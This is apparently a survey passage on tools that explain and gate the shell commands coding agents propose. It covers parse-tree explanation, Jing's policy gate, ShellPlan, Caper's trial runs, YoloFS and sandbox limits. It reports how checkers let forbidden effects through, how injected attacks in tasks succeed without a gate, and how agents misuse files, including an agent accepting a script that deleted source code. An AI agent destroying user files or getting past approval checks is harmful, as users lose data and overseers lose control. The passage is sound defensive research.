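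If a function's definition is in the same text as the call, a tool can explain the call from the function's body. It has to substitute that call's arguments, because the shell expands the body each time the function runs, not when it reads the definition. If the definition is elsewhere, the tool has to get it from the shell. In Bash, `declare -f mkcd` prints the definition of a function named `mkcd`, which the review prompt could show below the command. Starting a new non-interactive shell rules out aliases but not functions, because Bash can inherit functions from its parent process through the environment.

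### Pipelines

The tree of a pipeline contains the programs and their order, but not the data that passes between them. How serious this is depends on what the receiving program does with the data. These three lines look much alike:

```
curl -fsS https://example.org/list.txt | sort -u > list.txt
find build -name '*.tmp' | xargs rm
curl -fsS https://example.org/install.sh | bash
```

`sort` treats its input purely as data, so the server's response can change the contents of `list.txt` but not which file the command writes. The explanation "Overwrites `list.txt` with lines from example.org" therefore identifies the file that changes, even though the lines aren't known yet. The tool needs this one fact about `sort` from outside the parse tree.

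In `find build -name '*.tmp' | xargs rm`, `xargs` turns its input into arguments for `rm`. A tool that unwraps `xargs` can label the line "delete", but the parse tree contains none of the file names. Static analysis can sometimes narrow down the possible names by examining the command that supplies them. Here `find` prints only paths below `build` that end in `.tmp`, so it seems safe to write that only such files will be deleted.

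The command `find build -name '*.tmp' | xargs rm` can delete files outside `build`, because `xargs` splits its input at spaces by default. For a file called `build/old notes.tmp`, it passes `build/old` and `notes.tmp` to `rm`, which may then delete a different `notes.tmp` in the current directory. In `find build -name '*.tmp' -print0 | xargs -0 rm`, the `-print0` and `-0` options keep each path whole. A tool should say that this second version deletes only `.tmp` files under `build`, and describe the first as deleting "files named in the output of `find`".

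`bash` runs its input as a program, so the downloaded text can have any effect that the user's permissions and the sandbox allow. Downloading the script in advance would not reliably show what will run, because the server could send a different version the next time. The explanation should bluntly state "RUNS a script from example.org, effects unknown". The reviewer can ask the agent to save the script to a file and propose running it separately, so that there is time to read it first.

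Some programs other than shells also execute their input. `cat schema.sql | psql shop` sends a file of SQL statements to a database, and one of those statements may delete a table. A tool that recognizes `cat` and `psql` but describes the line only as reading a file omits the line's main effect. The reference data for each program should therefore record whether the program reads its input, uses it as arguments or executes it.

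### Effects written in a Makefile

A command can leave nothing to expand and still have unknown effects:

```
make clean && make
```

This line contains no variables, wildcards, substitutions or pipes, so the tree is complete. But the commands behind `clean` are in the project's Makefile.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two workspaces that differ only in their Makefiles. In one, `make clean` deletes `build`, which the next `make` can recreate. In the other, it deletes the source code in `src` and the repository's history in `.git`. An explanation based on the command's text would be the same in both.

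A tool could open the Makefile and show the lines under `clean`. It would need a parser for Make's own language, because in a line such as `rm -rf $(OUT)`, `$(OUT)` inserts the value of a variable, whereas in a shell it runs a command called `OUT`. `make -n clean` prints the commands with these values filled in, without running them, except for some lines, such as those that call Make again. Even then, one of the printed commands may be `python3 tools/clean.py`, and the tool would have to read that file too. A trial run avoids this search by recording what the command changes.

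### A gate that reports what it cannot read

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) tests a checker that marks commands it cannot work out. Its "realiser" expands a command and turns it into a structured record with the program's name, its arguments and the real location of each path. Its "gate" applies seven rules to this record and returns allow, ask or deny.

The realiser uses the files on the machine, so the gate receives the names that match a wildcard and not just the pattern. For pipelines, subshells, command substitutions and groups in braces, the realiser cannot list the resulting actions in advance and returns the status `MULTIPROC_UNDECIDABLE`. The gate fails closed on input that the realiser can't resolve, rather than allowing it. When the gate cannot read a construct, it states this in the reason it returns. Jing treats a reason that the caller cannot act on as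 a defect.

Marking a whole command undecidable is accurate but coarse. The example command would presumably be marked undecidable because it contains a pipeline, so the reviewer would not learn about the deletion. The harmless `grep TODO notes.txt | wc -l` gets the same status as a downloaded script piped into `bash`. Codex makes a similar tradeoff when it does not split complex scripts. An explanation tool with a full syntax tree can mark a single node, such as `$DIR`, as unknown and still explain the rest.

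Jing tested the gate twice on a fixed table of 61 cases, once with a declaration of the files each action was meant to affect and once without. The gate decided every case correctly both times. A perfect score on such a table is weak evidence, because an author can write rules that fit the cases.

Jing therefore also planted 50 faults in the gate's code, one at a time, and checked whether the tests noticed. They detected 46. The four undetected faults were these:

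- The list of privileged programs lacked `su`, which switches to another user.
- The gate chose the shortest matching directory rule instead of the longest.
- The gate did not follow symbolic links when it resolved a declared path.
- The gate ignored how many files a wildcard had added.

The first three point to cases that the tests lack. Whether the tests detect the wildcard fault depends on which files are in the test directory. After Jing deleted one file from it, the tests detected 47 faults instead of 46, although neither the gate nor the tests had changed.

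An explanation tool can return the right decision with the wrong explanation, so its developers need to test both. In an earlier round, the tests compared only decisions and missed six faults that changed the stated reason. Once the tests also compared reasons, they caught five of the six.

Jing also measured the gate's effect on 65 test scripts, of which eight were harmless. Without the gate, 25 of the other 57 had a forbidden effect. When the harness blocked every script that the gate denied, no script had a forbidden effect, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. When the harness also blocked scripts that received "ask", it blocked all eight harmless ones. The gate had returned "ask" 532 times across the scripts, but only for comments and other lines from the template that generated them, never for an action. After Jing removed those lines, the stricter policy blocked no harmless script.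 Without the same correction, a harness that prompted a person for each "ask" would have asked hundreds of pointless questions.

Jing names several limits:

- The gate judges each statement separately, so it does not carry a variable from one statement to the next. In `DIR=build; find $DIR -name '*.tmp' -delete`, it would miss a connection that ordinary static analysis can make.
- It covers only files, paths and programs. A network request may have no path for it to judge.
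- The test sets are small, and the same person wrote the tests, the rules and the planted faults, so all three may share a blind spot.

Two errors that Jing found during development show how easily a tool can mistake missing information for a harmless command. In one version, the realiser ignored a failed parse and passed on an empty list of arguments, so the gate had no target to judge and nothing to deny. In another, Jing relaxed a rule that sent every action without a path to review, so that commands that only print text could run. This also let through a recursive deletion whose path the realiser had failed to extract. Jing corrected both errors. An approval prompt should likewise distinguish "writes no files" from "found no files that it writes", because the second may only mean that the tool missed one.

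## Running only what was parsed, or showing observed effects

A checker parses a command string to decide whether it may run. The harness then passes the string, not the parse, to a shell, which parses it again. An explanation built from the checker's parse tree describes the checker's interpretation, but the command's effects depend on the shell's. If the two parses differ, the shell runs something other than what the reviewer approved.

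*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes the instructions that one harness gives its model for the shell tool. Commands such as `git status`, `ls` and `cat` run without approval, but all others need it. The harness then passes the command text to `/bin/sh -c`. On Ubuntu that shell is dash, so a checker that parsed the text as Bash would apply the wrong grammar. According to the instructions, the harness does not record which files a command touched, and they suggest running `git status` afterwards.

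In tests that Li published in November 2026, each of eight checkers allowed some commands whose observed effects broke the policy. A harness can avoid having the shell parse the command again after the check by executing the checked parse itself, as Li's ShellPlan does. Or it can do a trial run of the command and report what changed, as Caper does (Wu and colleagues, October 2026). Both papers are preprints, and the results below come from the systems' own developers.

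### ShellPlan

ShellPlan compiles a command into a plan, checks the plan and then executes that same plan. A plan resembles the syntax tree of a small part of Bash. It can contain simple commands joined by `;`, `&&`, `||` and `|`, with variables, wildcards and redirections, and a command substitution becomes a nested plan. Each program's name must appear literally in the text, so a plan can't contain `$SUDO apt update`. It can't contain loops or `cd` either. ShellPlan escalates such commands, which in a normal harness means asking a person.

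For each program in the plan, ShellPlan checks the policy and then the arguments. It has lists of permitted forms for 20 programs, including `find`, `grep`, `sort` and `git`. The list for `sort` leaves out the output option `-o`. A forgotten entry in these lists only causes an unnecessary question, whereas one in a list of dangerous options, which safe-chains uses for `find`, lets a command through. An earlier prototype without these lists allowed 32 of 55 test commands in which an ordinary inspection program writes a file or starts another program.

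If the plan passes, ShellPlan carries out the remaining steps that a shell would perform. It replaces variables with their values, matches wildcards, and checks the resulting arguments against the lists again, because a variable can add an option that was not in the text. It then opens the files for any redirections and calls the operating system to start each program with its final arguments.

Under a read-only policy, ShellPlan would escalate the example command because `-delete` is not a read-only form of `find`, the policy does not include `curl`, and `> list.txt` writes a file. ShellPlan could still represent the command as a plan. A harness could show the reviewer an explanation of that plan and, if they approve, execute that plan, so the explanation and the execution would share one parse. Li did not test this. It would not work for a `for` loop, which ShellPlan cannot compile. If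 a reviewer approved one, the harness would have to pass it to a shell, which would parse it again.

### What the two theorems guarantee

By the first theorem, if ShellPlan does not admit a command, it starts none of the command's programs and opens none of its redirection targets. If it admits the command, every program it directly starts comes from the checked plan, and no part of the command text goes to a shell. In both cases, it may also run a few fixed checks of its own, such as reading Git's configuration.

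The second theorem applies if every program in the plan has a list of permitted forms. The command can then write only to redirection targets that passed the checks, temporary files that `sort` creates, and Git's index, which `git status` sometimes refreshes. It starts no other programs except helpers that trusted configuration specifies.

Both parts of this second guarantee depend on two assumptions:

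- The environment variables, configuration and programs outside the workspace are trustworthy. If someone has replaced `grep` on the machine, the theorem does not limit what the replacement does.
- Each listed program behaves as its list implies.

Li tested part of the second assumption on the installed programs. For all 1,213 options tested, ShellPlan's parse matched the program's behavior on whether the next word was the option's value. An earlier round had nine mismatches. The later result is good evidence for the tested versions, but a new version of `sort` would need a new test.

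The theorems do not limit what a command can read. ShellPlan can admit a `cat` command that prints a private file, because Li left confidentiality out of scope. A user can also allow `pytest`, `make` or `npm`, but these run code from the project, and the second theorem does not cover them.

A proof about a design does not rule out mistakes in the code. In two rounds of manual review and testing, Li found 33 faults in ShellPlan, 14 of which affected security. After repairs, a third round found one case where ShellPlan failed to protect a Git repository's internal files and one small difference from Bash in how `pwd` prints some paths.

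### What the restrictions cost

In Li's test of single commands, ShellPlan held back 12 of the 161 harmless commands, fewer than half as many as Codex or Mistral Vibe. It let through none of the 316 commands that do more than read.

Recorded agent work gives a much less even result. Li replayed trajectories, which are logs of an agent's steps, and counted how many read-only steps ShellPlan admitted:

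| Source of the trajectories | Read-only steps | Admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs | 456 | 343 (75.2%) |
| OpenHands, a coding agent | 108 | 0 |

Every command in the OpenHands trajectories begins with `cd /workspace/<project> &&`. ShellPlan does not support `cd`, so it could not handle any of these commands. Across both sources, `cd` and `nl` (which numbers lines) accounted for 198 of the 221 escalations. Both gaps look fixable. Li suggests tracking the current directory in the compiler and adding a list of permitted forms for `nl`.

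Li also gave ten harmless tasks to each of ten models. With ShellPlan, the models completed 74 of 100, compared with 93 without a gate. In 90 further runs with an attack in the task, the attack succeeded 62 times without a gate and never with ShellPlan.

The loss on harmless tasks was mostly among weaker models:

| Models | Tasks | Completed without a gate | Completed with ShellPlan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
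| six frontier models | 60 | 60 | 56 |
| four smaller models | 40 | 33 | 18 |

No person was available to approve escalated commands, so the agent had to find another way or fail. Four of the ten tasks were also deliberately designed to call for syntax that ShellPlan does not support. The figure of 74 therefore probably underestimates how well a capable model would do in ordinary work. A human approver would let more tasks finish but would have to answer more prompts.

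By replacing the shell, ShellPlan takes on the job of behaving like Bash. Its results matched Bash's exactly in all 343 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified trajectories. From a collection of 1,523 other commands it admitted 434, and one of these gave the wrong output:

```
echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)
```

Bash prints `test=hello world`, but ShellPlan prints only `test=` because it does not pass the pipeline's data to the command inside the substitution. This error does not damage files, but an agent that receives the wrong output may take a wrong next step.

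### From trial runs to Caper

ShellPlan decides before anything runs, so it gives a reviewer no more information about what `make clean` will delete than any other parser does. Tools that run a command on trial are older than today's coding agents. *maybe(1)* (Kitt, 2016) documents `maybe`, a program that runs a command, intercepts its file changes and reports success to the command without making them. It then lists the changes and offers to run the command for real. The second run may differ from the first. If another program creates a `.tmp` file between the two runs, a `find` command that deletes `.tmp` files will also delete the new one, which was not on the list the reviewer saw.

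A newer tool, `try`, avoids the second run. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, by Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, describes how `try` gives a command a private view of the real files and collects its changes in a separate layer. It then lists the changes and, if the person agrees, applies the recorded ones. For `find . -name '*tmp*' -delete`, the paper's listing shows `./tmp_build/` and `./tmp.log` as deleted, names that a parser could not produce from the command's text.

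Caper uses a trial run to decide on each shell command that a coding agent proposes:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there once, with the network off, and records the command's requests to the operating system. The agent does not receive the output yet.
3. It reduces the recording to a short report of effects.
4. A language model reads the report together with the user's task, the conversation and the command, and answers "allow" or "block".
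5. If the answer is "allow", Caper keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The third step matters because most of a raw recording covers things like the libraries a program loads at startup. On one benchmark, the median recording was 62.5 KB and the median report was 0.9 KB. The report keeps file changes (including the changed lines for small text files), connection attempts, output, and reads of protected files such as `.env`. It also shows whether the run finished and how many events it leaves out.

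Fixed rules produce the report, so a reader can trace each entry to a recorded event. But unlike a manual-page entry, the report for a given command depends on the files on the machine.

Suppose that `DIR` contains `build` and that `list.txt` has 120 lines. Simplified, a report for the example might look like this:

```
DELETED    build/a.tmp
           build/cache/b.tmp
CHANGED    list.txt, 120 lines -> empty
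NETWORK    connection attempt by curl, failed
```

The first two lines name the files that the text doesn't specify. The third appears only because the trial runs with the network off. Caper keeps the trial's result, so approving this run would leave `list.txt` empty.

Wu and colleagues note that a harness can allow connections to selected servers, such as those that supply software packages. This would solve the problem for a plain download, because a rollback removes the downloaded data. It would not be safe for a request that changes something on the server.

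A script's text can reveal more about its network access than a trial run does. Wu and colleagues include a report on a script that tried to go online. The report identifies the attempts by port 53, which programs use to look up server names, while the script's text contains the name `example.org`.

### Harmful outcomes with a model as approver

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which an agent can cause harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data, while carrying out a development request. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version is always a mistake.

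| Approval system | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 19.7% | 71.6% | not applicable |
| six existing systems | 14.8–21.2% | 35.3–94.1% | 0–15.7%, for the five that block commands |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The gap on YoloFS-Ext is large partly because Wu and colleagues built the benchmark so that the harm is always a deleted or overwritten file, which comparing files before and after the run is bound to show. The gap is smaller on SABER, which has more varied harms. Wu and colleagues corrected errors in SABER's automatic scoring, but Caper's rate is also lower under the original scoring (9.0%, compared with 16.0–23.4% for the others), so the correction does not explain the difference.

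Caper has a cost too. The agent safely completed 48.6% of the SABER tasks with it, against 57.4% with no approval system.

For anyone building an explanation tool, another experiment is more informative. Wu and colleagues gave the same approver different evidence about the YoloFS-Ext tasks:

| What the approver received | Harmful outcomes | Safe twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
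| the same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| the same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A language model made the predictions from the command and the files it refers to. The predictions reduced harm at least as much as observation did, but they did not reduce false alarms. The approver blocked every safe twin whose tool was a compiled program, because the predicting model could not read the program. A mechanical predictor that reads only text would not be able to read it either.

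Because the approver is a model, these results do not show whether the report helps people. With a weaker model as approver, the report reduced blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. A person who skims the report might do no better than that model.

Trial runs also let a person review a whole session at once instead of every command. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 31 of them, an uninformative approval prompt was among the causes. They propose YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts or discards them. It also shows the agent what each command changed, so the agent can undo its own mistakes.

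In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent undid the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes, which were then left for the user. One of these was a deployment script that copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. A person might well have objected, but Zhong and colleagues used an automated driver to measure user interaction, so this study also provides no evidence from human reviewers.

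YoloFS is also one of the six systems in the comparison with Caper, where it had harmful outcomes in 35.3% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks. Wu and colleagues judged the files before any user had reviewed them, so that figure includes damage a user could still have rejected.

### What each could tell a reviewer

ShellPlan and Caper would contribute different facts to an approval prompt:

| Command | From a checked plan | From a trial run |
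| --- | --- | --- |
| `find $DIR -name '*.tmp' -delete` | the exact arguments, once ShellPlan has expanded `DIR` | the names of the deleted files |
| `make clean` | the program and its argument | the files that this Makefile deletes |
| `curl -fsS https://example.org/list.txt` | the address | a connection attempt, or the downloaded data if the harness admits the server |

A plan does not show what a program does with its arguments unless the tool also has a description of that program, and a trial run shows only what happened during that run. If `./cleanup.sh` deletes old backups only on the first day of the month, a trial on the seventh reports no deletions. The report is correct for that run, which is the one Caper keeps, but it would be a poor basis for choosing "always allow".

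Observed effects can also be hard to interpret. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, `make migrate` updated a database and removed three of its tables. The report showed only that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The approver inferred data loss and blocked the command. If the update had added as much data as it removed, the file size would not have revealed the loss.

Long reports are another problem. Caper limits a report to 8 KiB and summarises file changes if there are too many. A build can create thousands of files, so the summary could include an unwanted deletion only in a count. A report for human readers should probably list deletions separately, before newly created files.

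### Where a sandbox is still needed

A trial run executes the command, so Caper needs a sandbox to keep the command's effects in the container until the approver decides. Rollback alone is not enough. *AgentRewind* (2026), which describes a system for restoring an agent's workspace, lists effects that survive a restoration, including network requests, calls to external services and changes in processes outside the workspace. Some local changes also survive. The system's snapshots omit empty directories, so if the example command deleted an empty directory called `cache.tmp`, the system would not restore it.

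Reading a secret also can't be undone once the agent or a server has received the content. Caper therefore withholds the output and keeps the network off. YoloFS instead asks the user before a command reads sensitive files, and its prompt shows the file as well as the command.

The trial-run tool `try` offers less protection. Its project page, *Do, or do not. There is no try*, warns that it is a prototype, not a full sandbox, and that it allows network calls. The later paper describes an added option to turn off the network, but Lamprou and colleagues still intend `try` to protect against everyday accidents, not hostile code.

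ShellPlan needs a sandbox because its proofs don't cover everything a command does, such as running project code through `pytest`, and because ShellPlan itself may have bugs. Its decisions never loosen the sandbox, whereas allow rules in Codex can. Li also connected ShellPlan to Codex, but in that trial ShellPlan ran commands outside Codex's sandbox, under an account with few privileges, so the trial does not show how well ShellPlan and a sandbox work together.

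In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox was unsuited to the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites or builds, and the harness then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox. Repeated offers lead users to switch the sandbox off. A sandbox also does not prevent damage from actions it allows. If it allows writing in the project directory, the example command can still delete `.tmp` files there when `DIR` is empty.

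For a reviewer, the sandbox supplies a limit that holds whatever the command's text leaves open. If the harness enforces such a limit, an approval prompt can state it next to a program that the tool cannot explain:

```
UNKNOWN EFFECTS   from: ./deploy.sh
                  can write only below /home/kim/site
                  no network access
```

The reviewer still does not learn what the script does, but may not need to know more before letting it run if another machine has a complete copy of that directory.
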